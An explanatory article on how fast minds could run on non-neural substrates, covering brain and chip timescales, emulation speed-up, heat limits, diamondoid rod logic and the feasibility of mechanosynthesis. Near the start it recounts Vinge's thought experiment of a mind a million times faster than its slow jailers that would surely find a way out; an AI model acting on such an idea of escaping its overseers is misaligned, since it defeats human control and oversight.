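# Computing Substrates Faster than Neurons and the Possibility of Fast Digital Experience

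## How fast brains and computers work

A substrate is the physical material and mechanism that carries out a computation or supports a mind. The human brain is a substrate of living cells, which signal to one another in thousandths of a second. Engineers have built or designed many others, from silicon circuits to sliding rods of diamond-like carbon, with parts that switch thousands to billions of times faster. If one of them could run a system organised like a brain, that system might do a day's thinking in a second of clock time. Distance and heat limit how fast it could run. Whether such a system would experience anything, and how long its experiences would last, are separate questions for philosophy and the science of consciousness.

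Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised molecular nanotechnology, estimated in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that machines could think about a million times faster than human brains. The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, asked readers to imagine being locked up at home by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. He argued that the prisoner would surely find a way out within some years of their own time. Vinge called this kind of advantage "weak superhumanity", but he did not think it the most important kind, because a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight.

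In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later put numbers to the argument. They wrote that the fastest neurons fire 1,000 times a second and that the fastest axons (the long fibres that carry a neuron's output) conduct at 150 metres per second, half a millionth of the speed of light. They concluded that it should be physically possible to build a brain that computes a million times as fast as a human one, without making it smaller or changing its software. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an undated web supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains a more cautious estimate, that on existing hardware machine superintelligences could probably think at least 10,000 times faster than people. Neither estimate rests on a measurement of a working mind.

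### The brain's timescales

A neuron sends its output as spikes, electrical pulses that travel down the axon. An average spike lasts about a millisecond, but the quickest are much shorter. *Cellular and synaptic specializations for sub-millisecond precision in the mammalian auditory brainstem* (Keine and Englitz, 2025) reviews neurons in the hearing pathways whose spikes are only 0.2 to 0.5 milliseconds wide at half their height. These circuits can detect a difference of 10 microseconds between a sound's arrival times at the two ears, about a hundredth of the length of an average spike. The brain's timing can therefore be much finer than the length of its spikes, and a computer model that advanced in one-millisecond steps would lose some of what the brain does.

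The figure of 1,000 spikes a second is accurate only as a maximum. *High Frequency Burst Firing of Granule Cells Ensures Transmission* (van Beugen, Gao and colleagues, 2013) reports bursts of tens of spikes at rates above 800 a second in small neurons in the cerebellum of unanaesthetised rabbits and mice. The fibres that feed those cells can reach about 1,000 a second, according to earlier recordings cited in *Bassoon Speeds Vesicle Reloading at a Central Excitatory Synapse*. Some cells in the cat's visual cortex exceed 500. These are specialised cells firing in bursts, and most neurons in the cortex fire far less often.

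Neurons connect at synapses, junctions that a spike usually crosses by releasing a chemical, which also takes time. *Plasticity-dependent, full detonation at hippocampal mossy fiber–CA3 pyramidal neuron synapses* reports experiments that stimulated single nerve terminals in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, while recording from the receiving cell. The cell's response began after 1.06 milliseconds on average, took a few more milliseconds to rise, and then decayed with a time constant of 134 milliseconds. A single incoming spike made the receiving cell fire only about 12% of the time. Much of a neuron's work is therefore adding up inputs over a period far longer than a spike.

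The figure of 150 metres per second is a more doubtful guide to the brain, because long-distance signals inside the cortex seem to travel much more slowly. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* cites speeds of up to 27 metres per second for cortical axons in monkeys. It estimates that a signal would have to travel at about 30 metres per second to cover the longest human fibres, which are about 15 centimetres long, in 5 milliseconds. The typical connection may be slower still. In the preprint *White matter conduction in the human brain is mostly slow*, Romero-Santiago, Yáñez-Ramos and colleagues (2026) combined brain scans with electrical stimulation through electrodes already in place in 17 patients for clinical monitoring. Most connections in the four large fibre bundles they examined were slow, and fast ones were rare.

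The senses are even slower. *Welfare and Felt Duration* (Mogensen, 2025) reports, citing the science writer Ed Yong, that human photoreceptors need 30 to 60 milliseconds just to begin signalling the brain. If each spike-and-synapse step takes two milliseconds, someone who brakes a fifth of a second after a light changes has had time for perhaps a hundred steps in a row. The brain can do so much in so few steps because billions of neurons work at once.

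### The timescales of chips

Current processors run at roughly 2 to 6 gigahertz, or 2 to 6 billion clock cycles a second. A logic gate, a small group of transistors that computes something like "A and B", switches in around ten picoseconds (trillionths of a second). The clock has to run slower than that because each cycle must leave time for a signal to pass through a chain of gates and settle.

| | Brain | Present electronics | Approximate ratio |
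|---|---|---|---|
| Basic switching event | spike, about 1 ms | logic gate, about 10 ps | 100 million |
| Highest repetition rate | about 1,000 per second | 2–6 billion cycles per second | 2–6 million |
| Signal speed | about 30 m/s in cortex, 150 m/s in the fastest axons | about half the speed of light on a circuit board | 1–5 million |

Mogensen, citing the economist Robin Hanson, similarly says that electronic circuit boards can signal millions of times faster than neurons do, and can change their internal states billions of times faster than neurons react. The ratio depends heavily on which two events one compares. A gate performs one trivial logical operation when it switches, whereas a neuron's spike reflects the combined input of thousands of synapses.

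### Whole brain emulation and the speed-up factor

A mind's speed has to be measured against something, and the clearest case for comparison is whole brain emulation, also called uploading. An emulation is a hypothetical computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce how it functions. In one route described by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, technicians preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and scan the slices under microscopes, finely enough to capture the neurons, their connections and whatever else matters to the brain's operation. They combine this map with a theory of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, then run the resulting model on a powerful computer. Nobody has done this for a human brain, but if it worked, the program would have roughly the personality, memories and habits of thought of the original.

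An emulation has a well-defined speed-up factor, k, which is the number of seconds of the original brain's activity that it runs through in one second of clock time.

k = subjective time ÷ clock time

Subjective time here means the time the original brain would have needed for the processing the emulated mind has done. At k = 1 the emulation runs at the same speed as a living person's brain, and below 1 it runs slower.

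| k | One clock second holds | One clock day holds | A subjective year takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 millisecond | 86 seconds | 1,000 years |
| 1 | 1 second | 1 day | 1 year |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | 2.7 years | 8.8 hours |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 27 years | 53 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 11.6 days | about 2,700 years | about 31 seconds |

To an emulation, the outside world would seem to slow down by the same factor. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe an emulation at k = 1,000 that watches through a camera as somebody drops a coffee mug, and that finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails before the mug lands. Their timing is right, because a fall of one metre takes 0.45 seconds, or seven and a half minutes of subjective time. An ordinary camera taking 60 pictures a second would deliver a new one only every 17 subjective seconds, so the emulation would see the fall as a series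 of still images.

Subjective time in this sense depends on how fast the brain's basic operations run, not on how long a period feels. People misjudge how long they have been waiting, and a stimulant can make an hour seem crowded. Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat such cases as distorted perception of time, because the drug probably leaves the speed of those operations about the same. It may instead make the brain jump between thoughts more often, with less subjective time spent on each. In an emulation at k = 1,000, every process would speed up by the same factor, so nothing inside it need seem hurried.

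The definition applies only when there is an original brain, or at least a kind of brain, whose seconds of activity can be counted. A chess program has no biological original, so saying that it "thinks a million times faster than a person" can only mean that it finishes some particular task sooner.

### Why a gigahertz chip is not a brain running a million times faster

Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, while computer chips run at billions of cycles a second. Component speed is how quickly a single part changes state, and clock speed is how many basic steps a digital machine takes per second. The speed-up factor, k, describes the whole system and also depends on how many steps the system needs to reproduce one second of brain activity, so dividing a chip's clock speed by a neuron's firing rate does not give k.

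A human brain has about 10^14 synapses. In an invented but roughly realistic example, an emulation must update each synapse once per millisecond of brain activity, or 10^17 updates per subjective second. A processor that ticks a billion times a second and completes one update per tick would need 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to emulate that one second. The emulation would run at one hundred-millionth of the brain's speed (k = 10^-8), even though the processor's parts are far faster than neurons.

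In general, k = R ÷ C, where R is the number of updates the machine completes per second of clock time and C is the number needed to emulate one second of brain activity. In this example, 100 million processors dividing the work perfectly would raise k to 1. Reaching the millionfold figure would take 10^14 processors, one for each synapse, and every message between them would have to arrive a million times sooner than it does in the brain. Real chips complete many operations per tick, which raises R, but they also spend many ticks waiting for data from memory, which lowers it. These figures don't refute Bostrom and Yudkowsky, whose claim is about a brain made entirely of faster parts, which nobody has built, and not about an emulation on one ordinary processor.

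The value of C is uncertain, and estimates have differed enormously. Vinge reports that at a workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation in August 1992, a minority of participants thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believe, in which case the same machines could have fallen short by a factor of ten billion. Hardware is much faster now, but that does not resolve how much detail an emulation must include. Vinge also noted that underpowered hardware could still produce an artificial mind, but a "literally slow" one.

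Running more minds in parallel is different from running one mind faster. A thousand emulations at k = 1 and a single emulation at k = 1,000 both produce a thousand subjective seconds every clock second, but each of the thousand emulations experiences only one of those seconds. Extra processors can always add more minds, but they can speed up one mind only to the extent that its work divides into parts that can run at the same time. A train of thought in which each step depends on the last does not divide that way.

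### Functionalism and experience

Functionalism is the view that having a mind depends on how a system's states are causally organised, not on what the system is made of, so a copy of a brain's workings in silicon could have a mind. On this view, pain is whatever state is caused by injury and in turn causes distress, avoidance and a wish for it to stop. Neurons can play this role, and in principle transistors could too. Vinge reports that participants in the 1992 workshop generally agreed that minds can exist on nonbiological substrates, though he says this was to be expected at a meeting on how to build a thinking machine. Opponents of functionalism hold that a mind, or at least a conscious one, needs particular biological or physical properties that a computer program does not reproduce.

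"Experience" here means what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. By the standard definition, from Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?", a creature has conscious experience if there is something it is like to be that creature. A person with toothache meets this definition, and a brick presumably does not. Bostrom and Yudkowsky use the word sentience for the capacity to have such experience, including the capacity to suffer. They distinguish it from intelligence and self-awareness, which they allow an artificial system might conceivably have without feeling anything. Their discussion of the fast emulation with its newspaper supposes that an emulation could be sentient, but speed alone gives no reason to believe this. From a k of a million, we know how much processing has taken place, but we need a further argument to conclude that anybody has had 11.6 days of experience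 in a second.

### The heat of computing

Fast computing makes heat, and physics puts a floor under part of it. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least a certain amount of heat into the surroundings:

E = kT ln 2

In this formula, k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, not the speed-up factor. T is the absolute temperature, and ln 2 is about 0.693. Near room temperature (300 K), the result is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, or 3 zeptojoules. This minimum follows from the second law of thermodynamics. Erasing a bit that might be 0 or 1 forces two possible states into one, and the physical disorder the bit loses has to leave as heat. Present chips release far more than this minimum at each operation. If an emulation erases a fixed number of bits per subjective second, running it a thousand times faster means getting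 rid of at least a thousand times as much Landauer heat every clock second.

Reversible logic can avoid the Landauer limit. An ordinary AND gate takes two inputs and gives one output. When the output is 0, any of three input pairs could have produced it, so the gate loses information. A reversible gate's outputs contain enough information to work out its inputs, so it need not dissipate the Landauer minimum at each step. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any computation reversibly. It keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards to clear its memory without erasing information. This takes extra steps and storage. Real devices also lose energy to friction or electrical resistance, and they generally lose more per step the faster they run, so reversible logic saves the most energy in machines that can run slowly.

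## Diamondoid mechanical computers: the designs and their calculated speeds

Eric Drexler's rod logic, one of the best-known proposals for a computer built atom by atom, would compute by sliding rods about a nanometre wide. Thomas Fowler exhibited a calculating machine in the 1840s that worked in much the same way, with wooden rods. Drexler's rods would be diamondoid, meaning that their atoms join in stiff, dense networks like those of diamond. He developed the design in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), and in the 1992 book *Nanosystems*.

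Nobody has built rod logic. The speeds and powers below are calculated from the assumed shapes, stiffnesses and friction of parts that no factory can make.

### How rods compute

In rod logic, two rods with knobs along their lengths cross at right angles. The first rod slides to one of two positions, which stand for 0 and 1. In one position, one of its knobs blocks the path of a knob on the second rod, and in the other the path is clear. A clock mechanism then pulls on the second rod through a spring. If the path is clear, the rod slides by about a nanometre. If it is blocked, the rod stays where it is and the spring stretches. The second rod's position therefore depends on the first rod's, and its other knobs can block or clear the paths of further rods. Sliding an unloaded knob into place takes little force, but the knob can then hold back a much harder pull, so signals don't fade as they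 pass from rod to rod.

A NAND gate outputs 0 when both its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. One design runs two input rods across an output rod, with the knobs arranged so that each input rod blocks the output rod when its input is 0. The output rod can therefore slide only if both inputs are 1, which makes the device a NAND gate if sliding stands for 0 and staying in place stands for 1.

| Input A | Input B | Output rod | Output value |
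|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | blocked twice, stays | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | blocked by A, stays | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | blocked by B, stays | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | clear, slides | 0 |

Any logical function can be built from NAND gates like this one. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999), a survey of nanoscale engineering, summarises Drexler's design and gives the volume of one such gate as about 16 cubic nanometres.

After the gate produces its output, the rods slide back in reverse order, output first and inputs last, and the stretched springs return most of their energy to the drive. Because the input rods hold still until the output rod has returned, the mechanism never loses the record of its inputs, so it need not release the minimum heat that Landauer's principle requires for erasing information at each step. Frank (2018), in *Back to the Future*, a history and defence of reversible computing, lists Drexler's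 devices among the early detailed designs for reversible hardware that did not rely on semiconductors.

Rod logic does dissipate energy in its memory. Drexler's register stores a bit as the position of a small ball in a channel with a movable barrier in the middle. The ball represents 0 at one end and 1 at the other. In Freitas's simplified account, erasing and rewriting the bit goes as follows.

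1. The barrier drops, and the ball wanders freely over the whole channel. Its old position is lost.
2. A rod with a spring pushes the ball to the 0 end. This halves the space open to the ball, and the work of doing so, about kT ln 2, turns into heat.
3. To write a 0, the barrier simply rises again. To write a 1, an input rod first pushes the ball back against the spring to the other end, and then the barrier rises.
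4. The spring rod withdraws. If the input rod compressed the spring, the drive can recover that energy now.

The unavoidable cost falls entirely in step 2.

To build a processor, Drexler arranged the rods in programmable logic arrays. An array has a set of input rods, a set of intermediate rods that cross them, and a set of output rods that cross the intermediate ones. The knobs' positions determine which function the array computes. Suppose the output should be 1 whenever A and B are both 1, or C and D are both 1. One intermediate rod computes A NAND B, another computes C NAND D, and the output rod computes the NAND of those two results. An array therefore needs three successive rod movements, however many terms its functions contain. Freitas gives a switching time of 0.1 nanoseconds for rods of this size. Three strokes out and three back would take 0.6 nanoseconds, which fits within one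 cycle of a 1-gigahertz clock.

### Drexler's benchmark processor

Drexler's benchmark design has a million gates, 100,000 logic rods and 10,000 registers, with a flywheel to store energy between strokes. According to Freitas, it would fill a cube about 400 nanometres on a side, weigh about 10^-16 kilograms, complete about a billion operations a second and use about 60 nanowatts. Its volume would be roughly a tenth of a typical gut bacterium's. Each gate takes up 16 cubic nanometres and each register 40, so the logic and registers fill only about a quarter of the cube, which leaves room for the drive, flywheel and housing.

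The power figure can be checked from its parts. Freitas gives 0.013 zeptojoules of heat per gate per cycle, and the Landauer minimum for a register is about 2.9 zeptojoules at 300 kelvin. If every register erases a bit on every cycle:

Gates: 10^6 × 0.013 zJ × 10^9 per second = 13 nW

Registers: 10^4 × 2.9 zJ × 10^9 per second = 29 nW

The sum is 42 nanowatts rather than 60. Real erasure releases somewhat more heat than the minimum, and the drive will also lose some energy. If the registers account for the whole shortfall, each releases 4.7 zeptojoules a cycle, about 1.6 times the Landauer limit, which is believable. So the total does follow from its assumptions. The registers probably produce most of the heat, even though there are a hundred gates for every register, because a gate releases only 0.013 zeptojoules, less than a two-hundredth of the Landauer limit. The design and most of the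 arguments about it depend on that very low figure for the gates.

An earlier estimate of the loss was some 80 times higher. In a newsgroup post, *Energy dissipation per gate operation of 10^-24 joules* (Merkle, 1989), the computer scientist Ralph Merkle estimated that rods switching in 50 picoseconds at room temperature would lose about one zeptojoule per operation. He compared rod logic with a proposed superconducting device that would lose a thousandth as much at 4 kelvin but run 20 times slower, and noted that slowing and cooling the rods would remove most of the difference.

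Sixty nanowatts is a trivial amount of heat for one isolated processor, but the processor is so small that the power density is enormous:

60 × 10^-9 W ÷ (400 × 10^-9 m)^3 ≈ 10^12 watts per cubic metre

This is about a megawatt per cubic centimetre. The human brain uses about 20 watts in 1.3 litres, or 0.015 watts per cubic centimetre, so the benchmark processor's power density is about 60 million times higher. Without cooling, a solid block of these processors would heat up by several hundred degrees within a millisecond.

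Drexler proposed pumping a refrigerant through a branching network of channels at near the speed of sound. Cooling each cubic centimetre of machinery with ordinary water would take about five litres a second, even if the water warmed by 50 degrees. A cooler that removes 100 watts per square centimetre, as on a present-day chip, could cool a layer of processors only about a micrometre thick, which is two or three processors deep. A thicker block would require spacing the processors out or running them more slowly.

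The invented emulation in the previous section needed 100 million gigahertz processors to reach k = 1. That many benchmark processors would use 6 watts and fit in a cube a fifth of a millimetre on a side. Storing ten bits for each synapse would add about a tenth of a cubic millimetre, at the density Freitas gives for memory made of register rods. The 10^14 processors for k = 1,000,000 would take up only about 6 cubic centimetres but use 6 megawatts, enough for several thousand homes, so heat would become a problem long before volume did. These estimates are optimistic, since they assume that the work divides perfectly and that messages between processors take no time or energy.

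### A computer made only of links and joints

Rod logic has many kinds of moving part, and its rods slide against their housings. *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (Merkle, Freitas and colleagues, 2019) describes a design with only two kinds of part, stiff bars and hinges that let the bars turn in a plane. Every bar is permanently connected to its neighbours, and the logic needs no springs, clutches or sliding knobs.

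The basic unit is the four-bar linkage. Two upright bars of equal length stand on a fixed base and carry a crossbar between their tops, with a hinge at each corner so the frame can lean. Upright means 0 and leaning means 1. A third upright of the same length leans with the other two if it is parallel to them. If it stands at a different angle, it would have to swing the crossbar through a different arc, so the whole frame jams.

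A lock uses this jamming. It consists of two four-bar linkages, one above the other, with a connecting bar that acts as an extra upright for both. At the start all the uprights are parallel, and either linkage can lean. If the upper one leans, the connecting bar tilts with it and is no longer parallel to the uprights of the lower linkage, which therefore jams. The lock can be in the states (0,0), (1,0) or (0,1), but not (1,1). To get from (1,0) to (0,1), it has to pass through (0,0).

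The other mechanism is a balance, a bar with a hinge at each end and one in the middle, where the input pushes. If a lock has jammed one end, only the other end can move, so the locks steer the push down one path or another. Each bit has two lines, one that moves for a 0 and one that moves for a 1. In a NAND gate, the inputs first set the locks, and then a clock signal pushes on a main balance. The movement follows the free path through further balances and locks and moves one half of the output lock. Chains of similar cells serve as memory, copying a bit from one cell to the next in four clock phases. A push can travel at most two cells before it meets a jammed lock, so forces do not build up across a large machine.

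The design is reversible, so running the clock backwards moves bits back along a chain of memory cells from the outputs to the inputs. Merkle and colleagues also give a layout for a Fredkin gate, which has three inputs and three outputs. The gate swaps the second and third bits if the first is 1 and otherwise leaves them unchanged. Applying it twice restores the original bits, so no information is lost.

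Merkle and colleagues estimate the heat produced by friction in the hinges, each of which would rotate around a single chemical bond. A hinge that turns through about a radian at 100 megahertz loses roughly 2.4 × 10^-27 joules, and a complete lock, with several hinges, loses about ten times as much, or around a hundred-thousandth of the Landauer limit. Since this kind of friction grows in proportion to speed, a rod-logic gate slowed to 100 megahertz would lose 1.3 × 10^-24 joules, some 50 times more than the lock. But the model lock is nearly 400 times as bulky as one of Drexler's gates, with 120,695 atoms and dimensions of about 27 by 32 by 7 nanometres.

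The friction figure comes from an earlier study that simulated a single rotor, attached to a housing by its hinges, turning through full circles. Nobody simulated a working computer, or even a complete lock going through its cycle in atomic detail. Merkle and colleagues say that the long bars of a real gate could change the drag, that neighbouring rotors might disturb one another, and that the clock would have to store and return energy with very little loss.

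### Thermal motion and errors

At room temperature every part of such a machine jitters. For a part held in place by something springy, the typical size of the jitter depends on the temperature and the stiffness:

σ = √(kT ÷ s)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the part's position, s is the stiffness in newtons per metre, and kT is about 4.1 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvin. A diamond rod with a cross-section of one square nanometre and a length of 100 nanometres has a stretching stiffness of about 10 newtons per metre. The far end of the rod therefore wanders by

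√(4.1 × 10^-21 ÷ 10) ≈ 2 × 10^-11 metres

or 0.02 nanometres, about an eighth of the length of a carbon–carbon bond. The hinges of the link design come out much the same, because Merkle and colleagues calculated a sideways stiffness of 13 newtons per metre for one of them.

An error would require a much larger displacement than this. In a normal distribution, a displacement of more than seven standard deviations in a given direction has a probability of about 10^-12. For this rod, seven standard deviations is 0.14 nanometres, well short of the nanometre or so that a knob travels. A practical rod would be softer because it has knobs and gaps, and its housing would also flex. But the jitter grows only as the square root of the softness, so a rod 25 times softer would still have a standard deviation of 0.1 nanometres. Thermal vibration, a longstanding worry, therefore seems unlikely to shake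 the bits out of place, at least in parts this stiff.

Drexler's target was an error rate of 10^-12. A processor with a million gates running at a gigahertz performs 10^15 gate operations a second, so it would make a thousand errors every second if that rate applied to each operation. In *Reliability of nanocomputers* (1991), Merkle answered this sort of concern by saying that 10^-12 was only a design objective and that small changes would lower it dramatically. Doubling the size of the parts would double their stiffness and bring the rate well below 10^-24. Cooling them to 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, would bring it far below 10^-40. Designers could also shorten the rods, because Drexler's logic element had 16 inputs and 16 outputs, and its reliability depended on how much the rod stretched between the most distant pair.

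Merkle's scaling is sound. The error probability falls exponentially with stiffness, so a modest increase in stiffness makes errors far rarer. At an error probability of 10^-24, the benchmark processor would make about one error in 30 years, although the 10^14 processors of the millionfold emulation would together still make 100,000 errors a second and would need error correction. But Merkle's reply covers only jitter around a fixed position and does not address the heat that rods give off while they move.

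### Friction and the energy of motion

Whatever takes energy from a moving part through friction also pushes it at random, and the fluctuation–dissipation theorem relates the size of these pushes to the strength of the friction. Critics have used this against rod logic, saying that Drexler analysed the vibrations within a rod more carefully than the random motion of the rod as a whole. A 100-nanometre diamond rod weighs about 3.5 × 10^-22 kilograms, and its random thermal speed is about 3.4 metres per second. To travel a nanometre in 0.1 nanoseconds, it has to average 10 metres per second, which is only about three times its thermal speed.

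One critic argued that a rod could drift by about 0.7 nanometres during a cycle, enough to cause an error. Defenders answered that knobs and channels hold the rod in place at the ends of its stroke, with forces far stronger than the thermal ones. The critic accepted that the original claim fails if the mechanism works as described, but maintained a separate objection about heat. Rapid strain disturbs the thermal vibrations of the atoms even in a flawless block of diamond, and some of the energy turns into heat as the vibrations settle. Drexler's figures for friction are already close to that limit for a perfect solid. Loose rods that slide and knock against one another should lose far more energy, and the critic estimates that the true losses are 100 to 1,000 times higher than Drexler's figures.

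Nobody has measured the friction of such a part, so it is not obvious who is right. With losses 100 times higher, a gate would release 1.3 zeptojoules per cycle, about half the Landauer limit. With losses 1,000 times higher, it would release 13 zeptojoules, more than four times the limit, and reversible operation would offer little advantage. Across this range, the million gates would give off 1.3 to 13 microwatts, and the power density would rise to between 20 and 200 megawatts per cubic centimetre.

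Slowing the clock would help, because the power lost to friction falls with the square of the clock rate. Each operation loses energy in proportion to speed, and a slower clock also means fewer operations per second. To bring the gates back to 13 nanowatts, the processor would have to run 10 to 32 times slower, at 30 to 100 megahertz. The critic agreed that larger and slower rods would eventually work, and doubted only that they could compete with transistors. Even 30 megahertz is 30,000 times the highest firing rate of a nerve cell, although the machine would need more processors for the same throughput.

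Seet, Ouldridge and Doye (2022), in *Simulation of reversible molecular mechanical logic gates and circuits*, raise a related problem that also applies to the link design. Moving parts must start and stop every cycle, and at useful speeds their kinetic energy is much greater than kT. Unless the drive recovers nearly all of this energy, the loss far exceeds any saving from good bearings. Engineers measure this recovery by the quality factor, Q, the ratio of the energy in a vibrating part to the energy it loses per radian of oscillation. The fine cantilevers of atomic force microscopes reach a Q of 1,000 to 10,000 in ultra-high vacuum at 10 to 100 megahertz. Seet and colleagues expect logic gates to have a considerably lower Q, because the gates are neither perfectly rigid nor perfectly elastic.

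In the link design, losses in the drive could far exceed hinge friction. Merkle and colleagues assume that a mass of 9 × 10^-22 kilograms swings at up to 6.28 metres per second. At that speed its kinetic energy is about 18 zeptojoules, roughly 700,000 times the energy that the lock's hinges lose to friction. If the drive were as good as the best of those cantilevers, it would still lose about 1.8 × 10^-24 joules per radian, some 75 times the hinge friction. With a Q of 1,000, it would lose ten times as much. The published dissipation is therefore best read as covering only the hinges. A whole machine would probably dissipate much more, although even the higher of these two losses is less than a hundredth of the Landauer limit.

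To get around the problem, Seet and colleagues designed a NAND gate so light that it stays close to thermal equilibrium while it works, and simulated it with the random kicks it would receive in air at room temperature. A rotating electric field drives the parts, and each step of the motion ends in a stable position with a barrier high enough to prevent most accidental changes. At 2.87 gigahertz, the highest speed they tried, one gate and its drivers carried at most 0.3 kT more kinetic energy than heat alone would give them. Drag replaced inertia as the main source of energy loss.

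Joining the gates together was harder. Directly connected gates made too many errors, and the team had to add signal boosters and several separately timed controls before a half-adder, a circuit that adds two bits, would work reliably. The simulation is good evidence that thermal noise alone does not rule out mechanical logic at gigahertz speeds. It is rather weak evidence about how any given diamondoid part would behave, because it treated clusters of atoms as single beads that correspond to no particular molecule.

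### Slower than electronics, and proposed anyway

Mechanical logic computes by moving atomic nuclei, while electronic logic moves electrons. The time a given force takes to move an object a given distance rises as the square root of the object's mass. A carbon atom weighs about 22,000 times as much as an electron, so it takes about 150 times as long to move, and a logic rod contains many thousands of atoms. A push travels along a diamond rod at roughly the speed of sound in diamond, which Freitas rounds to 10,000 metres per second, while electrical signals can approach the speed of light. He puts the limit for nanomechanical switching at about 50 picoseconds and expects electronic devices of the same scale to be 1,000 to 10,000 times faster.

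When Freitas was writing, a desktop computer performed about 10^8 operations a second, so a gigahertz mechanical processor smaller than a bacterium would have been ten times faster. Electronic processors now exceed a gigahertz, and their gates switch about five times faster than the quickest diamond rods, so speed alone is no longer a reason to choose the rods.

The mechanical designs offer a lot of computing in a small volume using very little energy. Seet and colleagues cite an estimate that a standard transistor needs at least about 100 kT of energy to switch.

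| | Speed | Energy lost per operation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transistor, estimated lower bound | – | 4 × 10^-19 J |
| Landauer limit for erasing one bit | – | 2.9 × 10^-21 J |
| Rod-logic gate, as calculated | 1 GHz | 1.3 × 10^-23 J |
| Link-and-joint lock, hinge friction only | 100 MHz | 2.4 × 10^-26 J |

If rod logic lost 1,000 times more energy than Drexler calculated, it would still lose 30 times less than that transistor. For a system as parallel as a brain, this efficiency could matter more than the speed of each switch, because the energy saved can run more processors at once.

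Another reason to study mechanical designs, Freitas remarks, is that they are easier to understand and model than nanoelectronic ones, and that they scale readily from large machines to small ones, which most nanoelectronic designs do not. They also resist electromagnetic pulses. In 1991 an engineer could use fairly ordinary mechanics to estimate how much a diamond rod would stretch and jitter, but the behaviour of an electronic switch a few atoms wide was much harder to predict. An appendix to *Nanosystems* defends this approach, which Drexler calls theoretical applied science, the study of devices that physical law seems to allow but that nobody can yet make. The benchmark processor was accordingly meant to be a computer that an engineer could analyse with some confidence, rather than the best possible one, so better designs could only raise the estimate of what molecular machinery might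 do.

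## Whether diamondoid parts can be made: objections and laboratory results

Building a rod-logic gate would require placing almost every one of a few thousand carbon atoms correctly. Diamond contains about 176 atoms per cubic nanometre, so a gate of 16 cubic nanometres would contain up to about 2,800. Each atom inside the solid bonds to four neighbours, and hydrogen or another element has to cap the spare bonds at the surface. The finished rods must then detach from the surface they grew on and slide inside a housing, with gaps of a fraction of a nanometre. Manufacturers already grow diamond from hot gas, but they cannot choose where each atom goes.

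Drexler proposed mechanosynthesis, which is the mechanical positioning of reactive atoms or molecules so that they bond at chosen sites. A stiff tool would carry a few atoms to a spot on the workpiece, press them into place and withdraw, leaving them behind. To make a million-gate processor, a factory would have to do this billions of times, with very few mistakes and many tools working at once.

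### The objections

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecule C60. He and Drexler published an exchange of letters in 2003. *Mechanosynthesis*, an article from a cryonics publisher sympathetic to Drexler, summarises Smalley's case as two problems, "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". The first is that a reaction depends on many atoms around the site, and there is no room for enough manipulators to control them all. The second is that a tool that grips a reactive fragment firmly enough to carry it may be unable to let go. Smalley also doubted that such precise chemistry could work without the water and enzymes that living cells use.

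Drexler replied that he had never proposed a separate finger for each atom. An ordinary chemical bond would already join the fragment to the tool, and the tool's stiffness and the shape of the site would limit what the fragment could react with. To make the tool let go, designers would choose one whose bond to the fragment breaks before the fragment's new bond to the workpiece does.

The physicist Richard Jones, who wrote the book *Soft Machines*, raised objections that apply to the finished parts as well as to their manufacture. Atoms at a surface lack some of their neighbours and may rearrange themselves to compensate. This matters a great deal in a part so small that much of it is surface. At room temperature the parts would also be in constant Brownian motion, the random jostling caused by heat, and small surfaces tend to stick together. The molecular machines in living cells are soft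 and use this jostling, and Jones thought engineers would do better to imitate them. Drexler's designs rely on hydrogen caps to keep the surfaces stable and on stiffness to limit the jostling. The calculations in the previous section support Drexler on stiffness, but whether a particular part would keep its shape depends on its chemistry.

In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies accepted that theorists could calculate how such factories might perform, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict their range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency. It recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

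There was little to report for most of the next two decades. *Nanotechnology* (1995, revised July 2026), an online notebook entry by a former enthusiast, argues that molecular technology has kept improving but has "very much not developed along Drexlerian lines". It adds that even researchers whom Drexler inspired mostly ended up working with wetter and more random chemistry. This describes the field fairly, but it is weak evidence about what is physically possible, because few laboratories had tried to build anything by mechanosynthesis.

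### Turning the microscope upside down

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, did try. Its method starts from the scanning tunnelling microscope, or STM, which moves a sharp metal needle less than a nanometre above a surface. A small electric current crosses the gap, and because the current drops steeply as the gap widens, it reveals the shape of the surface atom by atom. Researchers have used these needles to move individual atoms for more than thirty years. But they seldom know how the atoms at the needle's end are arranged, and the arrangement can change during an experiment, so the needle is a poor chemical tool.

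*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this. The microscope's moving tip is broad, flat silicon, and molecules standing on the surface below serve as the sharp probes. Passing the tip over one of these molecules produces an image of the tip. The tip is also the workpiece, so the same molecule can both image it and react with it.

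Each molecule is a rigid cage, made mostly of carbon, with three legs that attach it to the surface. A germanium atom on top holds a pair of carbon atoms capped by an iodine atom. An earlier CBN design, described in *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), carried a single carbon atom with two hydrogens instead.

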